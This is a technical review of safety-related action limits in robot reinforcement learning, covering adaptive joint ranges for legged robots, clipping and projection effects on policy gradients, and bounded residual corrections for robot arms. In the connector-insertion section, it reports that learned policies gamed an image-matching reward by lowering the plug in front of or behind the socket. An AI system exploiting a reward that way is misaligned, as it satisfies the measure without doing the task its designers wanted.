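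## How do tight action limits affect learning speed and final skill?

Tight action limits usually make a robot learn faster at first, but they cap its final skill if they exclude the best behaviour. A four-legged robot that can move its joints only slightly from a standing pose has fewer ways to fall over and a smaller range of actions to explore. With 12 joints, halving the range of each one leaves 1/4,096 of the original action space. But if running fast requires strides outside that range, the robot can't learn them however long it trains.

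### Walking after 20 minutes

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained a four-legged Unitree A1 without any simulation. The policy set a target angle for each of the robot's 12 joints 20 times a second, and each target had to lie in the range

[p − o, p + o]

Here p is the joint's angle in a standing pose and o is the largest allowed offset from it. This limit was 0.2 radians for the joint that swings each leg sideways and 0.4 radians for the other two.

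In simulation, the robot made no progress without the action limit. With the limit, training was stable and the robot reached its target speed. Each result is an average of ten training runs, but the experiment compared only these two settings, so it doesn't show how much wider the range could have been. On the real robot, centring the range on a standing pose with more deeply bent legs led to fewer failures.

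In all four runs on flat ground, the real robot learned to walk in under 20,000 steps, or about 20 minutes including resets. It took about as long on a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. The researchers also used an unusually data-efficient learning algorithm, so the limit was not the only reason for this speed.

### What the narrow range gave up

That robot earned full reward for reaching a modest target speed, so the narrow range did little to limit its reward. Smith, Cao and Levine (2023), in *Grow Your Limits*, trained a similar robot, the Unitree Go1, to walk as fast as it could. In simulation, policies with the fixed narrow range learned quickly but levelled off at about 0.5 m/s. Policies with the full joint range eventually did far better, but fell much more often during training.

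With the full range, the real robot moved too aggressively for the researchers to collect even a small amount of data. At a stiffness of 20 newton-metres per radian, the controller commands 8 newton-metres of torque for a target 0.4 radians from the joint's current angle, and 24 for one 1.2 radians away. Each fall also took up 5 to 10 seconds, enough time for 100 to 200 decisions.

### A range that grows and shrinks

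Their method, APRL (adaptive policy regularization), starts with a narrow range and widens it during training. The limit is soft. When the algorithm updates the policy, it looks for actions that maximise

Q(s, a) − σ Σ max(0, |a_i| − ε)

Q(s, a) is the estimated long-term reward for taking action a in state s, ε is the current limit, and σ is a constant set to 10. Actions within the limit incur no penalty. An action that exceeds it by 0.1 on one joint loses 1 point, so the policy will still choose it if its estimated value is more than 1 point higher than that of the best action within the limit. Because the penalty is part of the update and not the reward, the robot doesn't have to try a large action to learn to avoid it.

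The limit grows a little on every step. Meanwhile, the software trains a dynamics model, a second network that predicts the robot's next state. When the prediction error exceeds a threshold, the software cuts the limit to 90% of its current value, then lets it grow again.

Suppose the limit is scheduled to grow from 0.2 to 1 over 10,000 steps and has reached 0.6. One bad prediction cuts it to 0.54, and regaining the lost 0.06 takes about 1,300 steps, or just over a minute. Ten bad predictions in a row, which take half a second, cut it to 0.21.

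### What APRL achieved on the real robot

Smith and colleagues trained the Go1 for about 80,000 steps, or roughly 80 minutes of walking, with each method. With the fixed range, the robot learned faster at first, but its average speed peaked at 0.44 m/s, compared with 0.62 m/s with APRL.

They then tested both policies on new terrain without further training. The APRL policy finished the course about twice as fast on a slippery ramp and on grass, and almost four times as fast on a mattress. It also fell less. These results come from as few as three trials per test.

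The exception was a test with one thigh joint locked. The narrow-range policy performed much better, though the APRL policy overcame the problem after another 3,000 steps of training. Smith and colleagues also state that APRL lowers torques during training, but they give no torque measurements.

In simulation, they compared APRL with several alternatives:

- **No shrinking.** When the range only grew, the robot fell too often for this version to be practical on hardware.
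- **Hard clipping.** Clipping actions at the moving limit caused even more falls. The researchers say that scaling actions into fixed bounds also worked poorly. Clipping can bias the learning algorithm as well.
- **A penalty in the reward.** The policy earned a high reward without walking forward.
- **Predicting falls.** This approach came from Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, who had used a learned constraint on body tilt to reduce falls on a simpler four-legged robot. On the simulated Go1, the network that predicts falls needed tens of thousands of steps to become accurate, too late to prevent the early ones.

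The researchers state that formal safety was not their main goal and that APRL is not designed to prevent every failure. They accept some failures on a small robot but warn that failures could be a more serious problem on a larger one.

### Can a fixed range still be fast?

Robots trained with a fixed range can exceed 0.44 m/s. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) also clipped joint targets to within a fixed distance of a standing pose, and their 12 kg robot reached 0.85 m/s after about eight minutes of training data. The robot and learning algorithm were different, so this doesn't show that a fixed range is better than APRL.

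They also tested a more restrictive design, in which a gait generator makes the robot trot on the spot and the policy only adjusts where the feet go. The table gives the top speed and the number of falls during training for forward walking.

| Setting | Joint targets: speed (m/s) | Joint targets: falls | Gait generator: speed (m/s) | Gait generator: falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1.5 | several | 0.75 | 0 |
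| Real robot, office | 0.85 | 15 | 0.3 | 38 |
| Real robot, cobblestones | 0.25 | 19 | 0.33 | 39 |

The gait generator prevented every fall in simulation, but on the real robot it led to more falls than joint targets did, partly because its movements kept triggering the safety stop for joint limits. On the harder task of walking in any commanded direction, the real robot made some progress with the gait generator but learned only to stand still with joint targets.

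### Growing the torque limit

More recent work has applied growing limits to policies that command torques. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATA*, gradually raised a simulated four-legged robot's torque limits and control rate during training. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GPO*, isolated the growing range and applied it through a smooth function:

ã = β tanh(a / β)

Here a is the torque the policy requests, ã is the torque the robot receives, and β is the current limit. With β at 8 newton-metres, a request for 4 produces 3.7, while a request for 20 produces 7.9. Small requests therefore produce nearly the same torque as the range grows. If the software rescaled every action instead, the same policy output would command a larger torque each time the range widened.

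Liao and colleagues argue that a small range helps because it makes the learning signal less noisy. Their upper bound on the variance of each policy update is proportional to β², so halving the range cuts the bound to a quarter. But their analysis assumes that the requested torque never exceeds half of β. In that case the function reduces the torque by at most 8%, so the analysis doesn't cover a limit tight enough to restrict the robot much.

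In simulation, expanding the torque range slowly at first and then faster gave the best final reward, and expanding it linearly gave the worst. The shape of the curve may not fully explain this difference, because the linear schedule started at zero torque, while the published constants for the best schedule give a starting range of about 13% of the maximum.

On a real Unitree Go2, the resulting policy passed all ten trials in each of three tests: sideways pushes, difficult slopes and downward stomps. A policy trained with a fixed range passed none of the push trials, two of the slope trials and four of the stomp trials, but it was a weak baseline that tracked commanded speeds poorly even in simulation. All the training took place in simulation, so the experiment did not test whether the growing limit protects a real robot while it learns.

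### Arms that learn with small steps

Robot arms also learn better when the size of each movement is limited. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated arms learned assembly tasks with steps of up to 2 cm along each axis. With much larger steps, the arms moved wildly and failed to learn.

After the policies had learned with wide limits in simulation, the researchers prepared them for a real arm by reducing the maximum step to 1 cm horizontally and 2 mm vertically, so that the gripper would not press too hard. At ten decisions a second, the vertical limit caps the commanded speed at 2 cm/s. The researchers tightened the limits gradually, and only while the policy kept succeeding. Clipping the larger actions instead could make training collapse. The researchers report no comparison of contact forces with and without the tighter limits.

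*DexMachina* (2025), which trains pairs of robot hands to copy human demonstrations, likewise found that tighter bounds on wrist motion gave the best overall performance. But limits can be too tight, as with the tiny steps that made inserting a connector slow to learn. In *Bresa* (2025), which trained an arm to explore a maze by contact, one maximum action size worked better than the others tested.

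### Exploring with coordinated fingers

A robot hand can have more than 20 joints, and moving each one at random rarely produces a useful grasp. One remedy is to restrict the policy to a few coordinated movements, such as curling all the fingers together. This shrinks the search, but the policy can no longer move every joint independently.

In *EigenDEXplore*, Gupta, Lum and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit comes from restricting the actions or from exploring in a coordinated way. They applied principal component analysis to recordings of human hands to find the combinations of variables that account for most of the variation. For a hand with 22 joints, nine combinations captured 90% of the variation.

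In the restricted version, the policy could command only these combinations. In EigenDEXplore, it still commands every joint, and only the exploration noise follows human patterns:

q* = a + σ_q ⊙ η_q + Eᵀ(σ_e ⊙ η_e)

q* is the vector of joint targets and a is the policy's command. The second term adds independent noise to each joint. The third adds noise along the human combinations, the rows of the matrix E. The vectors η_q and η_e contain random numbers, σ_q and σ_e set the size of the noise, and ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication.

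On a simulated tool-handling task with loose accuracy tolerances, the restricted policy did better than one that explored each joint independently. Its early advantage faded when the tolerances tightened to 1 cm and 8 degrees. By the end of this longer training, EigenDEXplore reached 14.1 target poses in a row, compared with 4.9 for independent exploration, though each method was run only once. The restricted policy also did poorly at turning a large cube in the hand, which needs finger positions that are rare in human recordings.

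The advantage also held on real robot hands. Across four tool-use tasks, the EigenDEXplore policy completed 82% of the planned motion on average, compared with 33% for independent exploration. With the cube, it reached an average of 11.90 targets in a row, compared with 8.45.

These results suggest that engineers can speed up exploration without permanently restricting what the policy can do. They don't show that the method is safer, because the researchers trained both policies in simulation and did not measure contact forces. The noise also leaves the allowed range unchanged, so a real hand that explores this way still needs separate limits.

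*SLAC* (2025) builds safety into a restricted action space. The robot learns this space in simulation, with penalties for large actions, sudden changes, collisions and excessive force, then uses it to learn tasks on real hardware.

### When should a limit widen?

Software can widen a training range automatically, but engineers should set an outer limit that it can't change, because the force a connector pin can withstand does not depend on how well training is going.

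The simplest trigger is elapsed time, as in GPO. It doesn't depend on how the robot is doing, which is acceptable in simulation but risky on hardware.

APRL instead adjusts the action range based on prediction error, but predictable behaviour is not always safe. An arm pressing against a rigid wall hardly moves, so a model that predicts only its pose will be accurate even as the force climbs, and a rule based on that model would keep widening the range. APRL also shrinks the range only after something unexpected has happened, which may be too late to protect a fragile part.

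Measures of success can also be inaccurate. In simulation, Bohlinger and colleagues helped their joint-target policy learn to walk in every direction by adding new directions once the robot reached 95% of its target speed. They dropped this rule on the real robot because its speed estimates were too noisy and drifted. If an estimate drifts upwards, the rule could add new directions before the robot is ready.

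*Modernising Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation for Embodied Semantic Scene Graph Generation* (2026) expands the set of actions when learning levels off, or after a fixed amount of training if it hasn't levelled off by then. The second rule keeps training from stalling in a simulated navigation task, but on a real arm it could make more actions available to a policy that is still erratic.

A more cautious rule is to expand only where the estimated danger stays below a limit even in a pessimistic case. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) does this using an assumed cap on how quickly danger can change between neighbouring states. Suppose the force limit is 10 N, the highest plausible force at a tested setpoint is 7 N, and the engineer assumes that force rises by at most 0.5 N per millimetre. The robot may then move its setpoint 6 mm further. But if the controller's stiffness is 1,000 N/m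 and the hand is against a rigid surface, the force rises by 1 N per millimetre, so the 6 mm move brings it to 13 N, which is over the limit.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require a policy to satisfy the safety constraints in every one of a set of sampled models of the robot, rather than in a single model. They tested the method on real hardware. Unlike APRL, it comes with a proof that the robot stays safe throughout learning with high probability, provided that the assumptions about the robot's dynamics hold.

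## What does clipping an action do to the learning algorithm?

Suppose a policy samples each action from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the robot accepts only values from −1 to 1. About 42% of the samples lie above 1, and the robot executes all of them as 1. This clipping makes the learning signal noisier. It also biases the signal if the software treats the executed action as the one the policy sampled.

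### Same motion, different credit

Many learning algorithms, including PPO, follow the policy gradient, which is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises the expected reward fastest. They estimate it by averaging this product over many samples:

Q(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Q(s, a) is the expected long-term reward for action a in state s, π(a | s) is the probability density the policy gives that action, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. For a Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the derivative of log π(a | s) with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². A well-rewarded sample therefore moves the mean towards it, and for the same Q(s, a), a distant sample moves the mean more than a close one.

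In the example, a sample of 1.0 has a weight of 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, while a sample of 2.0 has a weight of 4.4. Both produce the same motion and reward, but the second moves the mean eleven times as far. The mean weight of all samples above 1 is 1.86. The differences average out over many samples but may not in a small batch.

*Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) removes this source of noise. For any sample above the bound, it replaces log π(a | s) with log P(a ≥ 1 | s), the logarithm of the total probability of drawing an action at or above the bound. In the example, every such sample then has the same weight, 1.86. The paper proves that this estimator has the same average as the ordinary one and a lower variance, provided the policy draws each component of the action independently.

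They also tested it on ten simulated control tasks, with 50 training runs per setting, each a million steps long. It significantly improved learning on seven tasks with PPO and on four with TRPO, a related algorithm that uses much larger batches. On simpler test problems, the benefit nearly disappeared with batches of 100 samples, and it shrank when few samples fell outside the allowed range.

### Does clipping bias the gradient?

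Petrazzini and Antonelo (2021), in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution*, argue that clipping does bias the gradient. For samples above an upper bound h, they give the bias as the average of

[Q(s, h) − Q(s, a)] · ∇ log π(a | s)

Whether the bracket is zero depends on what Q(s, a) means for an action the robot cannot execute. Fujita and Maeda treat clipping as part of the environment, so a command of 1.6 has the same value as a command of 1 and the bracket is zero. Petrazzini and Antonelo compare the value of the clipped action with the value 1.6 would have if the robot could execute it. A robot that always clips never executes 1.6, so the first definition applies and the ordinary estimator is unbiased.

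The bias becomes real when software puts the wrong action into one half of the product:

| Action in the probability | Action in the value estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | Executed | Right on average, noisy |
| Any beyond the bound, as one event | Executed | Right on average, less noisy |
| Executed, treated as a Gaussian sample | Executed | Biased |
| Sampled | Sampled, with a value guessed from executed actions only | Biased |

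To see the error in the third row, suppose that executing 1 earns a reward of 1 and any other action earns 0. The correct gradient for the mean is 0.42 × 1.86 = 0.78. If the software records each clipped sample as 1.0, each gets a weight of 0.4, and the gradient falls to 0.17. Once the mean reaches 1.2, the weight becomes −0.8, so rewarding the robot for executing 1 lowers the mean.

The fourth row concerns algorithms with a critic, a second network that estimates Q. If the critic trains only on executed actions, it has no data on actions above 1. If reward rises between 0.5 and 1, the critic's estimate may keep rising beyond 1. In that case, the policy will learn to output commands above 1, even though they are clipped and earn no more reward than 1 does.

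### When most samples are out of range

Even an unbiased gradient does not keep the policy's actions in range, because nothing penalizes overshooting. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) trained a Gaussian policy with PPO on a simulated racing game. In the one drive they examined, about 73% of the policy's sampled actions were out of range. The mean in the example above would have to rise from 0.9 to 1.3 to produce that share.

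The policy still drove well, averaging 897 points where 900 counts as solving the game. But overshooting the limit gives the algorithm less information about what smaller actions would do. When the policy's mean action is 2, only about one sample in 44 falls below the limit of 1, and the robot executes 1 the rest of the time.

Overshooting may also affect performance when engineers turn off random sampling after training. In the 2021 experiments on the same game, Gaussian policies averaged 890.5 points when they sampled their actions and 370.4 when they used the mean. The researchers don't explain the gap, but the car's steering presumably depended on the clipped samples.

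One remedy is to penalise sampled actions that fall outside the allowed range. The immediate reward then depends on how far outside the range the sample was, so Fujita and Maeda use the ordinary policy-gradient estimator for that reward and their clipped-action estimator for the rest of the return.

### Policies that stay inside the range

A squashed policy draws a number u from a Gaussian and sends the robot a = tanh(u), which always lies between −1 and 1. Samples of 2 and 3 become 0.964 and 0.995, so different samples remain different actions. The probability density needs a correction for the squashing:

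log π(a | s) = log N(u) − log(1 − a²)

where N is the Gaussian density. Without the correction, the software misjudges how random the policy's actions are, which matters for algorithms such as SAC (soft actor-critic) that reward randomness. Squashing also weakens the learning signal near the bounds. The slope of tanh is 1 at u = 0, 0.07 at u = 2 and 0.01 at u = 3, so an algorithm that improves the policy by following the critic's slope makes slow progress there.

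A Beta policy uses a distribution that exists only between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to

x^(α−1) (1 − x)^(β−1)

The network outputs the Beta distribution's parameters, α and β, and the software rescales the sample x to the robot's range with a = 2x − 1. Petrazzini and Antonelo trained five Beta policies and five Gaussian policies in a simulated lunar-landing game. With sampled actions, the Beta policies averaged 273.6 points and the Gaussian policies 219.0. Liu, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning*, used a Beta policy to make a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, ride a skateboard.

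Fujita and Maeda point out one advantage of a clipped Gaussian, which is that it can output the exact bound with high probability while the underlying Gaussian stays wide. This matters if the best action is at the bound, as it often is. With a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and an upper bound of 1, the clipped action equals the bound 98% of the time. For a Beta policy to put the same share of its samples in the top 1% of the range, α has to reach about 375 with β close to 1, which leaves almost no exploration.

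### Action aliasing

Clipping each axis is the simplest case of action projection. Projection can turn many unsafe actions into the same safe action, with the same next state and reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss of information action aliasing. If both components of an action must lie between −1 and 1, then (1.5, 0.5) and (3, 0.5) both become (1, 0.5). More information is lost at a corner, where both components are clipped, so (2, 3) and (5, 1.2) both become (1, 1).

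Engineers can treat a projection in the learning algorithm as part of the environment or as part of the policy. In the first case, the critic estimates the value of whatever action the policy outputs, safe or not. In the second, the critic estimates the value of safe actions only, and the algorithm differentiates through the projection to update the policy.

Suppose the policy outputs (1.5, 0.5) and the robot clips this to (1, 0.5) before executing it. The critic's slope there is (−2, 1), so lowering the first component or raising the second would increase the estimated value. But small changes to the 1.5 don't change the executed action, so the derivative of the clipped action with respect to that component is zero. The update becomes (0, 1), and the first component stays at 1.5 while that derivative remains zero.

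Treating the projection as part of the environment also leaves the policy stuck if the critic is perfect, because the true value is flat between 1 and 3. But a learned critic always has errors, and these often leave some slope for the policy to follow. Differentiating through the projection always gives a gradient of exactly zero there.

### Safeguard the environment or the policy?

Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable reward is the same either way. The updates are also identical for some algorithms, including A2C, which uses a random policy and estimates the value of states, not actions. The choice matters for algorithms with a deterministic policy, such as TD3, which improve the policy by following the critic's gradient.

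Simulated experiments compared treating the projection as part of the environment with differentiating through it. The tasks were a pendulum, a quadrotor drone, navigation with obstacles, and a building's energy system, with seven training runs per setting. With TD3 and no remedy for aliasing, treating the projection as part of the environment was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where differentiating through it was slightly better. Several runs that differentiated through the projection never converged.

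The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w ‖u − u_safe‖²

Here u is the policy's output, u_safe is its projection and w is a weight. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.25 for an output of (1.5, 0.5) and 4 for one of (3, 0.5), so the flat region now slopes back towards the safe set. This helps explain why Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues combined their drone's filter with such a penalty.

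When the projection is part of the policy, adding a penalty to the reward does not fix the zero derivative. An engineer can instead add the squared distance between the policy's output and the safe set to the policy's training loss, which pulls the output back to the edge of the set but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to predict future penalties. This critic can also move the output into the interior of the set. It worked better than the distance term on three tasks, but the distance term worked better in navigation, where the shortest safe path runs close to the obstacles.

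With the better of these two remedies, differentiating through the projection always matched or beat treating it as part of the environment and adding a penalty, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. For most projects, the environment approach with a modest penalty seems the sensible place to start. The penalty weight still needs careful tuning, since large penalties badly hurt performance on the pendulum.

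### Projection, replacement and masking

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared projection with two alternatives. Replacement discards an unsafe action and substitutes a safe one that need not resemble it, such as a random safe action or the output of a fail-safe controller. Masking lets the policy choose only among safe actions. For continuous actions, their version of masking shrinks the whole range to fit inside the safe one. If the full range is −1 to 1 and only −0.4 to 0.4 is safe, the three methods give these results:

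| Policy output | Projection | Replacement | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | any safe action | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | any safe action | 0.36 |

Masking avoids aliasing, but it changes even actions that were already safe and requires knowing the whole safe range, whereas replacement requires only one safe action. In these terms, Kiemel and Kröger's mapped accelerations are a form of masking, and their tested braking movement is a form of replacement.

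The benchmark tested five learning algorithms, with ten runs of each, on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. All three methods prevented every safety violation, while the unprotected policies still committed some after training levelled off. On the drone, random replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least. Masking did well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the drone.

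With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution, and moving an action to the edge of the safe set often left little room for the next one. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineer already has a suitable formulation of the constraints.

That advice may not carry over to robot arms. Both tasks reward staying near a balance point that is also safe, so a random safe action reduces the reward only slightly. If an arm has almost seated a connector, a random safe action could pull it back out, whereas projection would keep most of the intended motion. The policies in the main comparison were also trained without a penalty for unsafe actions, which is when aliasing hurts projection most. With a penalty, policies trained with either projection or replacement got more reward than the average unprotected policy.

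### Which action should the software store?

Learning software records each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. On-policy algorithms such as PPO use recent records and then discard them. Off-policy algorithms such as TD3 and SAC keep them in a replay buffer and learn from them many times. When a limit changes the action, the software can store either the intended action or the executed one.

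On-policy algorithms need the intended action, because the gradient depends on the probability of the action the policy sampled. Storing the executed action instead causes the error in the third row of the earlier table. In the benchmark, this hurt training with action replacement, and the effect was prominent with PPO. Replacement can change an action drastically, so the stored action might be one the policy was very unlikely to choose.

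Off-policy algorithms can work with records of either the intended or the executed action, but each choice has a weakness. A record of the intended action is accurate only while the limit stays the same. Suppose the policy outputs 0.9 and the limit reduces it to 0.4. If the engineer later raises the limit to 0.8, the old record still pairs 0.9 with the result of executing 0.4. This is a particular risk when the allowed range grows during training.

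A record of the executed action stays accurate when the limit changes, because it describes what the robot did. But a critic trained on these records is not trained on actions outside the safe set, so the software must also project the policy's output onto that set before the critic evaluates it. The record also cannot be used to penalize unsafe proposals, because it doesn't include the policy's original output. With a limit of 0.4, outputs of 0.5 and 3 are both recorded as 0.4.

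In the benchmark, storing the intended action with a penalty gave the best results for both projection and replacement. Storing the executed action worked better than storing the intended action without a penalty, but only for projection. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible and storing executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

Logging both the chosen action and the clipped action makes it possible to train on either one later. Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, plan to do this for an industrial arm that learns small corrections to a pretrained policy. In the replay data, they would pair the correction the policy chose with the motion that followed, and would never record a clipped command as the policy's choice. They have not yet tested the scheme.

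In imitation learning, the executed action is a reasonable target because the learner copies what the demonstrator's machine did. The racing study stored clipped actions for this purpose. After training on 20 such demonstrations, policies that sampled their actions averaged 758 points with a Beta distribution and 437 with a Gaussian, though each had only one training run.

### Why the best action is often at the limit

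Trained policies often use the extremes of their range because those really are the best actions under the reward. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain this with optimal control theory. They assume that the action affects the robot's motion linearly, as a motor torque does. At each moment, the best action a is then the one that maximises

b·a − c(a), with a between −1 and 1

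Here b is the future reward that each unit of action adds, and c(a) is the cost of the action itself. Without a cost, the expression is a straight line, and the maximum of a straight line is at one end. The best policy therefore switches between −1 and 1, which engineers call bang-bang control. The best action for three values of b shows what a cost changes:

| Cost of the action | b = 0.5 | b = 1.5 | b = 3 |
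|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Size of the action, abs(a) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Square of the action, a² | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

With a penalty proportional to the size of the action, the policy chooses either zero or the limit. A squared penalty produces intermediate actions, but the policy still chooses the limit when the extra reward outweighs the penalty. Squashed and Beta policies do not remove this incentive, because they change how the policy samples actions and leave the reward unchanged.

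To test the theory, Seyde and colleagues trained policies that could choose only the minimum or maximum for each component of the action. These policies generally did as well as Gaussian ones across four learning algorithms and a range of simulated tasks. The Gaussian policies also drifted to the extremes, especially in the walking tasks.

Action costs made the Gaussian policies gentler but sometimes stopped them from learning the task. When reward was rare, they learned to save effort by doing nothing, while the two-valued policies, which could not save effort, solved the tasks. On a simulated four-legged runner, penalties on large and abrupt actions made the commands smaller and smoother, but the robot scored lower on the original reward.

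Seyde and colleagues warn that constant switching can wear out real machines, though they ran only simulations and did not measure wear. A robot's inertia smooths out rapid switching, so the motion and the reward may look fine even though each reversal loads the gears. The motors also heat up, as they do with jitter. A joint that alternates between full forward and full reverse torque gets about as hot as one held at full torque.

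Engineers should set each action bound at a level the hardware can withstand continuously, since a trained policy may spend most of its time at the bound. A rate limit can prevent instant reversals without a penalty on actions, but the policy then needs the previous command as an input, as it does with a smoothing filter.

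## Does a bounded correction to a conventional controller keep learning safe?

A bounded correction keeps a robot near its usual path only if the base controller pulls the robot back when the correction pushes it away. How far the robot can stray then depends on the strength of that pull as well as on the size of the correction. Engineers call the scheme residual reinforcement learning, and the robot executes the sum

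u = u_base + α·u_learned

Here u_base is the base controller's command and u_learned is the residual policy's output, whose components each lie between −1 and 1. The factor α sets the largest correction. With α at 0.02 m/s, the policy can change the hand's commanded velocity by at most 0.02 m/s along each axis. The base controller handles the parts of the task that engineers know how to program, such as carrying a plug to its socket, and the policy learns the rest, such as how to respond when the plug catches on the rim.

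### Nudging blocks without toppling them

In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on a real Sawyer arm. The arm had to lower a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over or moving them. The hand-written controller succeeded in all 20 trials when the standing blocks were straight, but in only two of 20 when they started turned by up to 20 degrees. With a learned correction, the arm succeeded in all 20 trials with straight blocks and 15 of 20 with turned ones. After 8,000 actions over about three hours, it had learned to nudge the turned blocks into line.

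Johannink and colleagues were motivated partly by safety. They name random exploration as a concern in factories, and they observed that a policy learning without the base controller moved through a wider range of states, which they call potentially dangerous. But they state no limit on the size of the correction and do not report forces or collisions. Their arm also ran on a compliant impedance controller built to tolerate contact, which may partly explain the lack of reported damage.

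### Plugging in connectors

Much of the same team then studied inserting electrical connectors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019) used as their base a proportional controller, which commands a movement proportional to the remaining distance to the goal. The learned policies saw only small greyscale images. In half the tests, the researchers shifted the goal by 1 mm. The table gives the percentage of successes over 25 trials on the real arm.

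| Connector | Base alone | Base alone, goal shifted | Learning alone | Learning alone, goal shifted | Base plus correction | Base plus correction, goal shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB | 100 | 60 | 36 | 32 | 100 | 80 |
| D-Sub | 100 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 64 |
| Model-E (waterproof) | 52 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 76 |

The base controller held the plug over the socket, which also stopped policies from exploiting the reward. The reward measured how closely the camera image matched a picture of the finished insertion, and policies without a base controller sometimes learned to lower the plug in front of the socket or behind it, where the image looked about right.

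These policies learned with SAC. When Schoettler and colleagues instead trained the correction from images with TD3, the arm never inserted the USB plug, although the base controller alone always did. They noticed that TD3's actions tended towards the edge of the allowed range. A correction that stays within its bound can therefore still make a working controller fail.

The paper describes the base controller as a way to reduce unsafe exploration but reports no measurements of force or damage. One version of the reward even encouraged the arm to press down once the connector was in.

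### How far can a small correction move the robot?

Suppose the hand follows velocity commands exactly and the base controller steers it back to a target at a speed of k times its distance from the target. A constant correction b pushes the hand away until the two speeds cancel:

k·e = b, so e = b / k

A correction of 0.02 m/s displaces the hand by a distance e of 2 cm when the gain k is 1 per second, and by 6.7 cm when k is 0.3 per second.

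A base controller that replays recorded movements without checking the hand's position does not pull the hand back when it drifts. If the policy acts 20 times a second, a correction of 0.02 m/s moves the hand 1 mm per step, or 10 cm over 100 steps in the same direction. An untrained policy that pushes left or right at random would typically drift only about 1 cm over those 100 steps, so the drift can grow as the policy becomes more consistent.

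Some base policies amplify the error, because a small displacement takes them into situations where they steer further off course. If each step enlarges the existing error by 2%, the same 1 mm corrections produce an error of 31 cm after 100 steps.

| Base controller | Displacement after 5 seconds | Eventual displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1 per second | 2.0 cm | 2 cm |
| Gain of 0.3 per second | 5.2 cm | 6.7 cm |
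| Replays recorded movements | 10 cm | no limit |
| Enlarges errors by 2% per step | 31 cm | no limit |

How far a correction can displace the hand depends on the units of the gain, which Schoettler and colleagues did not give for their gains of 1 sideways and 0.3 vertically. The robot's hand covered 5 cm in about ten steps, which fits gains per step rather than per second. If so, at ten steps a second, a correction of 0.02 m/s would displace the hand by 2 mm sideways and 6.7 mm vertically, a tenth of the distances in the table.

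If the correction is a force or a torque, its timing matters too. A steady 5 N correction moves a 5 kg hand 5 mm when the hand is on a spring of 1,000 N/m with light damping of 20 N·s/m. A correction that varies smoothly between −5 and 5 N about twice a second, close to the hand's natural frequency, makes the hand swing 1.8 cm to each side. Raising the damping to 60 N·s/m reduces the swing to 6.5 mm.

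An engineer can therefore calculate the worst displacement for a simple feedback controller, but has to measure it for a replayed or learned controller. Even a calculated bound on displacement does not limit contact force.

### Choosing the bound and phasing it in

In *Policy Decorator*, Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024) examined how to choose α when the base is itself a learned policy. They trained large networks to imitate demonstrations of eight simulated tasks, such as inserting a peg or hammering a nail with a robot hand. They then froze each network and trained a small residual policy on top, rewarding it only for completing the task.

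Plain residual learning, without their limits on exploration, often failed, and they give two reasons. Early random corrections pushed the robot so far off course that it never completed the task, so the policy had no reward to learn from. The corrections also often grew larger than the base policy's own actions. The researchers made two changes:

- **A bound.** They scaled the correction to between −α and α, usually starting with an α close to the typical action size in the demonstrations.
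- **A gradual hand-over.** On each step, the robot adds the correction with probability ε and otherwise follows the base policy alone. The value of ε rises from 0 to 1 over a set number of training steps.

With both the bound and the hand-over, success rates rose to nearly 100% on all eight tasks when the policy received exact positions instead of images. One type of base policy had started with success rates from 15% to 78%. In tests on stacking cubes and pushing a chair, a residual policy with neither change improved the base policy too little. The bound was essential, and the hand-over made learning even faster.

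The right bound varied widely between tasks. It was 0.03 for stacking cubes, where a small error topples the stack, and 0.8 for turning a pen using camera images, which is a large correction if the full range runs from −1 to 1. Within each task, a range of bounds gave similar final success rates, from 0.03 to 0.1 on the cubes and from 0.1 to 0.5 on the chair. A bound that was too small could lower the final success rate, and one that was too large slowed learning. A hand-over that was too quick could make training fail completely.

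Simulation hides a weakness of the hand-over as a safety measure. With ε at 0.1, a 200-step attempt still contains about 20 corrections, each of which can be as large as α allows. The command also jumps each time the correction switches on or off. On a real arm, raising α slowly from zero would limit the size of the early corrections, much as a growing action range does for a policy without a base controller.

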